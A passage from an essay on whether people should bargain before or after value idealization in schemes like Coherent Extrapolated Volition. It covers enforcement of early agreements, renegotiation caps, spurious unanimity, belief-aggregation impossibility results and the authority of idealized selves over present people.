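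This can be quite bad for present bargaining. Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, give the example of an economics department that can hire two people. The political economists have found a candidate they love, and the theorists would support her if they could count on getting their own choice next time. But once she has joined, nothing obliges the political economists to return the favor, so the theorists may block her until a candidate they like turns up as well.

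In the paper's model, two players divide one pie now and another that arrives later. Each values a different pie more. With an enforceable contract, each could have their favorite. Without one, they will break any early agreement about the second pie as soon as it arrives and divide that pie almost equally. They may do better to leave the first pie alone until the second arrives, so that they can trade one for the other. For example, if each values the other's favorite half as much as their own and discounts the future by 5% a period, they will wait if the second pie has more than about a 14% chance of arriving in each period. If they can divide the first pie bit by bit, they may eat some of it and save the rest.

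People bargaining now over extrapolation could face the same problem, with the second pie arriving after reflection. An ecologist who doubts that the welfarist's idealized self will honor a promise has a reason to leave some present question unsettled and keep it for a later trade. Without enforcement, then, bargaining first could turn into bargaining after idealization, and questions they could have settled now would be delayed.

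Once an AI is running the scheme, it could enforce the contract itself, but it would have to hold one of the people it serves to terms that their idealized self rejects. Before such an AI exists, enforcement is much harder. A great power about to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought suggests that rivals could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, but this works only if they can observe each other, care enough about the future and can't win by a single surprise move. They might delegate retaliation to AI systems that would carry it out even when it no longer served their owner's interests, but the other side would still have to check what those systems were programmed to do. Or they could build a neutral AI-controlled force together, which would require a great deal of trust in its design.

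A reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the Forethought paper, proposes that the US and China build a single "consensus" superintelligence that pursues the good. This would solve the enforcement problem, but the two governments would have to agree on what it should pursue, or at least on how it should find out. Another reply proposes that they instead agree not to build superintelligence until there is a broad consensus on how to do it safely.

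Courts might not do much to help private parties enforce such agreements. If governments auction new resources such as shares of the Sun's energy, people can bet money they already have and leave it with a third party. If governments hand those resources out to everyone, today's wealth may be tiny in comparison, so people would have to pledge their future shares to make a large bet. Forethought notes that in most common law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If nobody can own the resources, people might still agree to trade votes or political support.

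### Renegotiation, caps and escape clauses

A contingent agreement can set terms only for findings the parties have thought of. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, distinguishes not knowing which of several outcomes will happen from not knowing what the possible outcomes are. There may also be outcomes that people can name but don't understand. Reflection could easily produce findings of all these kinds. O'Keefe concludes that a lasting agreement may have to set limits on some binding decisions at the start and leave the decisions themselves until people know more.

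The parties can do this by agreeing in stages. Forethought imagines a deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next twenty years, with a promise to negotiate again before it ends. There is some evidence that time limits help. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set quotas for coffee exports. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing each year, wanted flexibility. They could agree because the treaty would expire. By the 1983 agreement, Brazil's quota had fallen from 39.2% of the total to 30.8%.

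Koremenos also studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and found that states prefer fixed terms when they are more uncertain about an agreement's consequences. Koremenos's earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), also links fixed terms to risk aversion. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. The agreements' subjects may explain some of that difference, but it makes sense that people argue longer over terms they expect to be permanent.

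But the parties may no longer be evenly matched when they renegotiate. Although Brazil still needed the other coffee exporters in 1983, the US might not still need China. If they made a deal at even odds and it expired when the US had a 99% chance of winning, the US would demand at least 91% of the resources, and the early deal would have protected China only until it expired. Knowing this, both might spend the whole term of the deal racing for a better position. O'Keefe suggests setting a default that applies if talks fail, such as a heavy payment from whichever side has gained the advantage. The parties could also let an independent expert decide, which avoids a deadlock but leaves them little chance to appeal a mistake.

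Forethought's simplest safeguard is a cap. If nobody can stake more than, say, 10% of their eventual resources, nobody can lose everything through a foolish deal. When people trade because they value resources differently, a cap reduces the gains proportionally. If Ben could sell Ava only a tenth of what he would have under the totalist view, her expected gain would fall from about 495 to 49. But a cap preserves much more of the gain when people are insuring against disaster. Suppose that whichever great power wins has to give the loser 1,000 of its 10,000 units. The winner then has 9,000 and the loser 1,001. At even odds, each side values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 in the race and 5,000 under an equal split. The winner would also be less tempted to cheat, since cheating would save it only a tenth of its resources.

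People could also agree to void a deal if a future AI model judges it unwise given what they could have known when they signed. Courts already release people from some contracts for duress or mistake, but usually not for poor judgment. Real mistakes are hard to tell from ordinary regret, because whoever loses will want to call the deal a mistake. If the model wrongly released Annie in a third of the cases where she lost to Adam, but never released him, his expected gain would fall from 1 to 0, leaving him no reason to sign. Voiding clauses therefore have to be rare or even-handed enough that the deal is still worth making.

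Forethought also considers letting people make large deals only if they can show that they understand them. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. A test might have prevented some of those sales, but it would also have blocked some trades that people had good reason to make, and someone would have had to decide who was wise enough to pass.

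### Waiting too long to commit

These safeguards all leave something open for later, but some agreements may be possible only if people commit early. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that faces threats from other AIs. It could adopt a surrogate goal, something fairly unimportant that it comes to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. Its opponents could demand as much as before, but much less would be lost if they carried out a threat.

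The agenda suggests that this may work only if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already cares about the surrogate would be hurt by threats against it, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An AI that fixes its demands first can be stubborn, because it expects the threats to fall on something it doesn't care about yet. Others could anticipate this and refuse to direct their threats at the surrogate.

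So if idealized selves commit to firm demands while reflecting, it may be too late for them to make conflict less destructive. Present people could perhaps agree in advance to make it less destructive, since they wouldn't have to settle how to divide anything. But hasty commitments can also be dangerous. In another of the agenda's examples, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource before either can see what the other has done. Present people could end up in the same position if each side rushed to bind its idealized selves to a favorable share before talking to the other.

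## Errors carried into early agreements

Early agreements work as insurance when people agree about the odds and share a risk. But people may also sign one because some of them are wrong about the odds, and such a deal can leave everyone worse off than they expected. The main reason to idealize first is that idealized selves would be less likely to make this mistake.

### A deal that both sides want for opposite reasons

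Suppose a policy gives A 10 if some event occurs and takes 20 from A if it doesn't, and does the reverse for B. A thinks the event is 90% likely and B thinks it is 10% likely, so each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and both support the policy. If the chance is really one half, each can expect ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. Whatever happens, one of them gains 10 and the other loses 20, so together they lose 10.

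No single probability would make the policy attractive to both. If the event has probability $p$, A expects $30p - 20$ and B expects $10 - 30p$, so A gains only if $p$ is above 2/3 and B only if it is below 1/3. Economists use the term spurious unanimity for cases like this, where people want the same thing for contradictory reasons.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so fighting makes sense only for someone who thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six (about 83%). Both turn up because each is at least 85% sure he will win.

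People can agree on a procedure in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both are happy to adopt a two-thirds rule. Millikan and Nannikan, the physicists who let an AI settle their dispute, were each confident of winning too. People might also accept an extrapolation procedure because each side expects to win.

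### Bets, trades and shared risks

Some deals between people with different beliefs are sound. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes an apple as much as two bananas and Bob likes a banana as much as two apples, so Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple. In the second, Ann and Bill each have a dollar and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is 2/3 and Bill thinks it is 1/3, so each expects to turn $1 into about $1.33. The two trades are mathematically identical, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about the price of oil, and liking different fruit involves no such error.

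The paper proposes a test to tell such cases apart. A deal passes only if everyone affected prefers it and there is at least one probability that they could all believe and still prefer the deal. The oil bet, the duel and A and B's policy all fail this test.

Agnes and Barry's deal passes. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor who cares only about the expected amount of money, thinks the chance is 30%. He invests the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. He would still invest at any chance above one in six, and Agnes would accept his money at any chance of success, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Deals between people who share the same uncertainty,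 such as A and B's agreement about the land, pass automatically.

The test is fairly lenient when applied to agreements about extrapolation. Alice and Bob each value getting their way at 1, losing at 0 and leaving to start a rival project at 0.3. Even if both are overconfident, their agreement passes, because they would also stay if each expected a 50% chance of winning. If leaving were worth 0.6, each would need at least a 60% chance of winning to stay, and they could not both have that chance if they agreed on the probabilities.

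An AI could run this test without knowing what anyone believes, as long as it knew what each outcome was worth to each person. But the test can't detect an error that everyone shares. If the ecologists and the animal welfarists both wrongly think that a forest is dying and agree to clear it, their deal passes the test, because both groups would want it at the probability they already accept.

### Why different beliefs are hard to combine

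An AI could try to work out a group's beliefs and values from those of its members and then act on the result. This is easiest if everyone accepts the same probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this case, which Mongin and Pivato restate. It assumes that each person maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group respects its members' unanimous preferences. The group must then maximize a weighted sum

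$$W = a_1U_1 + \dots + a_nU_n + b,$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility, the weights $a_i$ are positive and $b$ is a constant. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, concludes that an AI that doesn't maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities might choose something that every single person would reject. A commenter objected that the theorem rules out some fair bargains. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another with staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning a fight. Both would accept a coin toss, but neither would accept certain defeat. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum never strictly prefers the toss to both certain outcomes. One reply was that the agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI with the winner's goals.

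The theorem breaks down when people have different beliefs. Suppose the AI adds up what A and B each expect from a policy, using their own probabilities $q_A$ and $q_B$. If the policy leads to outcome $x_s$ in state $s$, that state contributes

$$a_A\,q_A(s)\,U_A(x_s) + a_B\,q_B(s)\,U_B(x_s)$$

to the total. In the opening example, with equal weights, A counts nine times as much as B if the event occurs, and B counts nine times as much as A if it doesn't. But an agent that maximizes expected utility in the standard way has a single utility function for every state. It can respect all of A and B's unanimous preferences only if they have the same probabilities or the same values, or if one of them counts for nothing.

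Hylland and Zeckhauser had already proved a similar result in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979). They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another. Under these conditions, the group has to take its beliefs from a single member. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility theorem for a much wider class of preferences, so more flexible theories of choice don't avoid the problem.

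Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, accept that the weights must change. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the color correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from sharing. Critch and Russell prove that any policy that captures all such gains must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot observes. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 9 to 1 in Alice's favor, and she gets the whole cake.

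At even odds, though, each can expect only 15 from this bet. Critch and Russell still recommend that shared AI systems settle bets this way to make sharing more attractive than racing, which is an advantage. But if the AI observed the results of reflection instead of the color of a cake, it would give more power to whoever had best predicted those results, and forecasting well doesn't seem to entitle anyone to a larger share of the future.

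### Which agreements should count

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, society should follow the preferences that people unanimously hold before they know how things will turn out. The ex post principle applies only to their unanimous preferences between the outcomes themselves. The ex ante principle supports A and B's policy. The ex post principle neither supports nor forbids it, because whatever happens, one of them will be glad they agreed and the other will wish they had refused. Society still has to weigh one person's gain against the other's loss.

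Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a shared preference gives society a reason to act only if people also share the reasons behind it. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbor. One group wants the bridge because they think it will end the traditional way of life. Another group loves that way of life, and wants the bridge because they think it will bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin thinks that an international organization deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give this agreement no weight.

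In the 2004 paper with the duel, Gilboa and colleagues turn a similar idea into a theorem. They require society to follow unanimous preference or indifference only between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. If society and its members all maximize expected utility, this condition holds exactly when society's utilities and probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. With equal weights, A and B's society would put the probability at one half and the policy's total value at −10, so it would reject the policy. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the duelists' agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel must be wrong.

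Averaging beliefs can discard evidence, however. Mongin and Pivato describe three possible states with probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A learns that the third is false and B learns that the first is false, so each is about 96% sure of the other likely state. Option $g$ gives each of them 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second, while $g'$ gives each of them 100 only in the second. Each expects 96 from $g$ and 4 from $g'$. They agree on the probability of every payoff, so under the restricted principle, society should choose $g$. But their combined evidence proves that the second state is the true one, so $g$ would give them nothing. The no-betting test would lead to the same mistake, because both also prefer $g$ at the original probabilities.

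Here both A and B are certain to lose, though neither has reasoned badly. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle would already know enough to pool their evidence. Mongin notes that in a similar case the error disappears once people tell each other their probabilities, because each can then work out what the other must have seen.

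Averaging probabilities also brings back the problem of timing. Suppose A thinks an event is 90% likely and B thinks it is 50% likely, and both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the event is false. A's probability falls to 50% and B's to 10%, for an average of 30%. If they had averaged first, they would have started at 70% and ended at about 21%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that also updates its beliefs rationally has to combine them geometrically, while still adding up values. Here that means multiplying A's and B's odds and taking the square root, which gives 25% whether they combine before or after seeing the evidence.

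### Correcting the facts first

An AI could correct people's factual beliefs before they bargain instead of rejecting some of their agreements. They would bargain using the AI's probabilities and their present values, which would be idealized only afterward. A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* suggested the first step, proposing that the AI look for unanimity among the preferences people would have if they shared its more accurate probabilities.

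This deals with the opening example. If the AI assigns the event a probability of 50%, A and B both refuse the policy. If it assigns 95%, A expects to gain 8.5 but B expects to lose 18.5, so B refuses. The same approach deals with the forest that everybody wrongly thought was dying. It also deals with the three-state example, because the AI can combine A's evidence with B's.

Correcting errors can also make good deals possible. In the earlier example, two people faced even odds of getting 100 units or 25, valued $r$ units at $\sqrt r$, and agreed to share. If each were instead 90% sure of being the lucky one, each would value the gamble at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, as much as a guaranteed 90.25 units. They have only 125 units between them, so no division would satisfy both. Once they accept that the odds are even, each will settle for anything above 56.25 units. Rival powers that are both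 confident of winning a race to superintelligence may be in the same position, so bargaining before correcting these errors could miss some of the insurance that makes early bargaining attractive.

But the AI's probabilities may not be the right ones to use. A reply to the commenter said that this probably depends on the nature of priors (the probabilities people hold before they see the evidence) and on whether everyone has the same ones. If A and B have different priors, they may still disagree after seeing everything the AI has seen. Replacing their probabilities with the AI's would then overrule them on a point where they may have made no mistake. Having everyone accept the same range of probabilities instead might not help either, because *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even then, a variant of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting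 people's tastes.

It is also hard to say when the AI has corrected enough. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, whose objection Mongin and Pivato discuss, argue that a final outcome in one description is still a gamble in a more detailed one. They construct a case in which the preferred option keeps flipping as more detail is added. In such a case, the deal depends on the level of detail at which the AI stops.

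### Facts and values in CEV's formula

CEV's formula lists knowing more, thinking faster and being more the people we wished we were as separate changes, so it may seem to keep facts and values apart. The diamond example is the clearest case of knowing more. Fred is wrong about which box holds the diamond, and correcting him doesn't change his desire for it. Even then, he might refuse to consider that he could be wrong or to discuss what should happen if he is, and still be indignant when box A turns out to be empty. Yudkowsky calls such a volition muddled. A facts-first scheme would need a rule for people who react this way, since they won't accept the corrections it offers before the bargain.

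"Thinking faster" involves more than learning facts. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would find a better way to get it, using three ropes and a teddy bear. But Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking smarter, including with more neurons, and a much smarter person might lose interest in bananas. A facts-first scheme that includes this kind of thinking has already begun to idealize people's values, but without it, people may bargain badly because they haven't worked out what follows from facts they already know.

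Facts and values are hardest to separate in Fred's plan to murder Steve. Telling Fred that his real motive is hatred corrects a factual belief, but given his moral views, it also changes what he wants to do. Fred also hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that if Fred learned there are no such beings, his wish to be free of hatred would survive and even grow stronger. Someone else might give up the wish after learning the same fact. So the AI can't always correct the facts and leave the values for later.

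The facts arguably include what a person's idealized self would want. If the AI includes this among the corrections, people who trust their idealized selves will adopt those wishes, and the scheme becomes idealize-first. People who don't will bargain with their present values, but they will know what reflection would lead them to want, so they can no longer insure each other against it. To avoid this, the AI would have to tell people how likely each finding is without telling them which one is true.

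### Losing the uncertainty along with the error

Better probabilities can themselves remove the reason for a deal. In the example with 100 and 25 units, let $p$ be the chance that the first person gets the 100. If the two share the 125 units, and each first takes as much as the gamble was worth to them, the amount left to divide is

$$125 - (5 + 5p)^2 - (10 - 5p)^2 = 50p(1-p).$$

This is 12.5 units at even odds, 4.5 if $p$ is 0.9, about 0.5 if $p$ is 0.99, and nothing if the AI is certain. Each improvement in the AI's forecast makes the two better informed but may leave them less to gain from a deal.

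Since the bargain is hypothetical, the designers could limit what the bargainers know. The AI could work out what the two would have agreed at even odds, even if it already knew who would get the 100. But people have had different evidence at different times, so the designers would have to choose which moment's evidence to use, and the choice would affect who gains. A contingent agreement between actual people avoids some of this problem. The AI could pool the evidence available when they sign, give everyone the same probabilities, and investigate further only afterwards. If the ecologists and the welfarists aren't sure whether insects feel anything, they could agree on terms for either answer and then let the AI find out. A clause that voids the deal for serious mistakes could protect them against some of the remaining errors.

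Some philosophers would not regret losing such deals. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. They discuss options that slightly raise everyone's expected value but leave whoever turns out worst off much worse off, with American guidance on mammograms as a real example. Their title suggests an argument against A and B's land deal, which gave everything to whoever came to care about the land more. Someone especially concerned about the worst off might want to divide the land under either finding. If so, they already know that they would reject the deal with full information. This is a serious objection, but it is about fairness. A and B had the odds right, so idealizing their beliefs first wouldn't have corrected anything.

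Even an agreement based on correct facts may not survive reflection. In Mongin's second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the traditional way of life will disappear and the poor will live more comfortably. One group wants the traditional way of life to end but dislikes the poor becoming better off, because they may then demand more political power. The other group wants the poor to live more comfortably but regrets losing the traditional way of life. Each thinks that the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too, though it is less worrying than the duel because nobody will be surprised by the result. But under the facts-first order, the second group would agree to build the bridge before reflecting on their values. If reflection then made them care more about the traditional way of life, they might come to oppose the bridge.

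## Whether present people are bound by what their idealized selves accept

If some supporters of a bridge would turn against it after reflection, an AI acting for them has to decide whether to follow their current opinion or the one they would reach. Idealize-first schemes follow the latter, so people may have to live with a bargain they never agreed to and whose terms they dislike.

### Correcting mistakes and making concessions

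*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post that crazy88 co-wrote, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it is water. If a friend takes the glass away, the drinker will be grateful once they understand why. Most people want others to correct mistakes like this. So when an idealized self refuses the bleach, it acts on a wish that the present person already has.

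In a bargain, though, the idealized self also gives things up. Suppose an ecologist's idealized self agrees that the welfarists may remove 60% of the suffering wild animals. The ecologist may trust its judgment about whether insects feel pain and still question its authority to trade the animals away. Similarly, a doctor may know better than a patient how to cure the patient's illness, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to sell the patient's house to pay for treatment. An actual agreement binds people partly because they chose to make it, and a hypothetical agreement lacks that basis. Its defenders can still argue that the terms are fair and good for everyone, which may be sufficient reason to accept it, but someone who is unpersuaded and rejects it doesn't break a promise.

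Yudkowsky writes that CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But the AI would act on the result anyway, so the ecologist could go on disagreeing and still lose the animals.

Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, no other human should claim to be carrying out his volition, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering. An AI might have neither fault. Yudkowsky also imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why his wish is dangerous, then grants it when Fred angrily orders it to stop talking. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. The example gives a good reason to overrule someone who is about to destroy himself by mistake, but a much weaker reason to hold him to a compromise that his idealized self accepted.

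### Whether the idealized self speaks for the original

Philosophers have argued about a similar relation in theories of what is good for a person. On Peter Railton's version, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want it. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this general approach is unworkable. In the post, crazy88 notes that such objections also bear on a variant of CEV Tarleton describes, in which each person's extrapolation finishes before the idealized selves negotiate a combined goal for the AI.

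Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper reviewed by Norlin (1995), argues that what is good for someone has to connect with what they care about. Suppose a person freely points out their friends' faults. To understand how this feels to the friends, the person's informed self has to empathize with them. But if the actual person has no empathy, they may not care what their informed self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to.

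In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves hard theorems. If the informed self bargained to satisfy its own desires, it might trade the laborer's garden for a mathematics library and consider that a good deal. Railton's version avoids this because the informed self has to consider what it would want the laborer to want, which is presumably the garden.

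But that works only if the informed self wishes the actual person well. Shemmer points out that if it wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the laborer, we should conclude that it was perverse, not that hard work was good for the laborer. We can't just require it to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory is supposed to define. The designers of an extrapolation scheme would face the same problem if they told idealized selves to get the best deal for the people they represent.

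Shemmer proposes, as a minimal test, that the actual person must be able, at least in principle, to reasonably accept the advice, even if only because someone they have good reason to trust could see the justification. If an informed self converts to a religion when the evidence permits the conversion but doesn't require it, the actual person could reasonably refuse to follow. Under this test, an idealized self couldn't give up the laborer's garden because of a conversion the laborer had no reason to share.

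Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us seek a wider view. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. Someone who lacks empathy may still wish they had it, and then their empathetic self represents something they care about now.

People's judgments about identity offer some support for the view that they are bound by what their idealized selves accept. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia’s “Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics”* discusses data suggesting that people may regard someone as the same person after a very large change for the better, but may doubt it after a smaller change for the worse. But an ecologist whose idealized self no longer cares about wilderness may not see that as a change for the better.

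### Whether one self could know enough

Sobel and Rosati also doubt that a single person could be fully informed. In crazy88's summary, Sobel holds that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may bias our judgment of another. An informed self might therefore have to live every life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at once. The memories might be very different from the original experiences, or the process might drive the person insane. Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. She argues that anyone able to appreciate both fully would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

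Norlin replies that these arguments work only against full information. An idealized self could instead know everything that the actual person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of Sobel's paper, likewise rejects the assumption that the judge must never make a mistake. This answer seems reasonable for bargaining, since a lawyer can represent a client well without having lived every life open to the client. Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, doubts that living a life always gives the best view of it. He would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any.

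Sobel also worries that an idealized self might find ordinary life so limited that it thinks the actual person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky suspects that this comes from a known inconsistency in human judgment, since people feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. An idealized self without this bias, and with an accurate model of the actual person's feelings, would see improvements to that person's life as gains instead of comparing that life with its own.

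A less extreme form of the problem could distort a bargain. When two people divide 10 units, and the first has a fallback worth 4 units while the second has none, Nash's rule gives the first person 7. But if that fallback is a way of life that the first person's idealized self finds worthless, and the idealized self still values the units as before, it will settle for 5, leaving the person 2 units worse off.

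### Many possible idealized selves

An ecologist who spends a simulated year in a rainforest and then a year in a slaughterhouse may end up with different values than if the order were reversed. Sobel makes the related objection that a person's informed views would keep changing over time, so they would have many informed selves, and there seems to be no good reason to pick the one from any particular moment.

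The post by crazy88 suggests forming a parliament of one person's possible selves, who vote and trade with one another. These selves are extrapolated from different starting times along different paths. Yudkowsky agrees that this is the best model so far, and thinks the number of voices is limited only by available hardware. But another commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person if people don't accept it as a final solution to conflicts between people.

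This also complicates the order of idealizing and bargaining, because bargaining now begins before anyone's idealization is complete. If seven of the ecologist's ten possible selves accept the 60% deal and three reject it, the AI needs a voting rule to determine whether the ecologist's idealized self has accepted it.

The ecologist could choose the rule, but may be unsure which one to pick. The idealized selves can't settle the question impartially, since each may approve of whatever process produced it, just as a brainwashed person might be grateful for the brainwashing. Yudkowsky argues that extrapolation has to start from the present person's idea of wisdom. The AI can ask what better definition of wisdom that person would choose if they knew more, then ask the resulting self for a further improvement, while tracking how far the result has moved from the original person. This avoids the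 circularity, but different sequences of improvements may still produce different idealized selves.

One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* would accept that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. In a bargain, the AI could treat a concession as accepted only if nearly all the plausible versions would make it, and leave the remaining choices to the present person. That person would then be partly deciding who to become, and no prediction about their idealized selves could make that decision for them.

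### Why idealization should matter at all

*Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) raises a more basic problem. We check a watch's battery because its reading is supposed to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, any reading would be right and we wouldn't need to check the battery. Similarly, if there are independent facts about what is good, better-informed people are more likely to find them. But someone who thinks that idealized people's responses make things good can't give this reason for idealizing. Sobel replied to the argument, and Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

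Norlin mentions a standard account of color on which something is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. The account defines yellow by how things look, but this is compatible with daylight being better than a red lamp for seeing colors. People largely agree about good conditions for seeing colors, but they agree much less about good conditions for forming values.

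The post by crazy88 points out that CEV is a method for finding out reasonably accurately what people value, whereas the philosophical theories try to define what people value. If the AI is looking for something that already exists, such as Fred's wish for the diamond, it has the same reason to correct errors as we have to check the watch. Arbital can't rely on this reply so easily, because it also defends a theory on which asking what is right means asking what one's idealized self would want.

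A more modest answer is that the AI should idealize people because they want it to. This gives present people a reason to accept corrections without assuming that a wiser self has authority over them in general. But it justifies only as much idealization as each person wants. Someone might let the AI correct their factual beliefs but not their loyalties, and an idealize-first scheme that corrected both would do more than that person wanted.

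### How contract theories limit idealization

Contract theories in moral philosophy also justify rules by what people would agree to under better conditions. They differ in how much they idealize people before the agreement, and why.

David Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they want. They bargain over considered preferences, which must be stable under experience and reflection, a much weaker requirement than full information. Gauthier wants to show that people have reason, given their own aims, to keep a fair bargain. If the bargainers' aims were very different from those of actual people, actual people might have no reason to keep the bargain.

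John Rawls changes what the parties know instead of maturing their values. They understand general facts about society and psychology, but a veil of ignorance hides their own talents, positions and ideas of the good life, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls uses a more demanding idealization elsewhere. As crazy88 notes, he defines a person's good by the plan they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. But the parties to the agreement don't know what that plan would be. Rawls also has the parties consider whether they could live by the principles they choose. Actual people can then test those principles against their own considered judgments and revise either the principles or the judgments.

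Gerald Gaus only moderately idealizes the members of the public. Each member has the reasons that the actual person would recognize after a respectable amount of good reasoning. The members rank proposed moral rules against each other and against having no rule on the matter, and a rule fails if any member would rather have none. Gaus keeps the idealization moderate because people hold each other responsible for breaking moral rules, and it makes little sense to blame someone for ignoring a reason they couldn't have been expected to find.

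All three theories put some idealization before the agreement, but none has people bargain with values that they would reach only after decades of reflection. This is partly practical, since people have to keep the rules they agree on. A superintelligence could enforce a deal that nobody understood, but it would still owe people a justification, and Gaus's argument suggests that they should be able to follow it. Yudkowsky is somewhat sympathetic to this. He can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but would want a comprehensible reason, because "otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care."

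### A veto for present people

The simplest protection would be to let present people reject the bargain. Yudkowsky asks in reply, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thinks any good future is guaranteed to contain something that would horrify us too.

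Arbital's ancient Greeks are in the same position when they look at their AI's plans and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They learn very little from that reaction if they would recoil from a wonderful future as well as a terrible one. A veto could still prevent some disasters, because the Greeks wouldn't have to understand modern values to see that a world of paperclips has no people in it.

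The Greeks could learn more by asking how their idealized selves came to give up on glorious deaths. Arbital proposes that moral change counts as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Change isn't progress merely because it happens later, since in a thousand years everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their brains. The Greeks could therefore accept a future that shocked them if they could follow the steps that led to it, and reject it if one of those steps was such an accident.

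For longer distances, they might need a chain of intermediaries, in which each slightly better-educated Greek vouches for the next. This resembles Shemmer's appeal to someone the person reasonably trusts. But a chain of small, reasonable-looking steps can still end somewhere nobody at the start would have accepted. Yudkowsky also guesses that a CEV would harm people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they might stop inventing their own philosophies. In his gradual alternative, a person's immediate decision already counts for something in their extrapolated volition, though a later self's predictable horror can outweigh it. As people become wiser, their decisions and volitions should come closer together, until people can vote directly.

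A veto would also affect the bargaining. Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units and their idealized selves would settle on 5 each, but present A will veto anything below 8. If a veto leaves both with nothing, B's idealized self does better by accepting 2. A therefore gains by being stubborn, but if B is equally stubborn, no division passes. Giving the veto to everyone collectively, or to a single Last Judge, would reduce this problem, but individuals would lose much of their protection.

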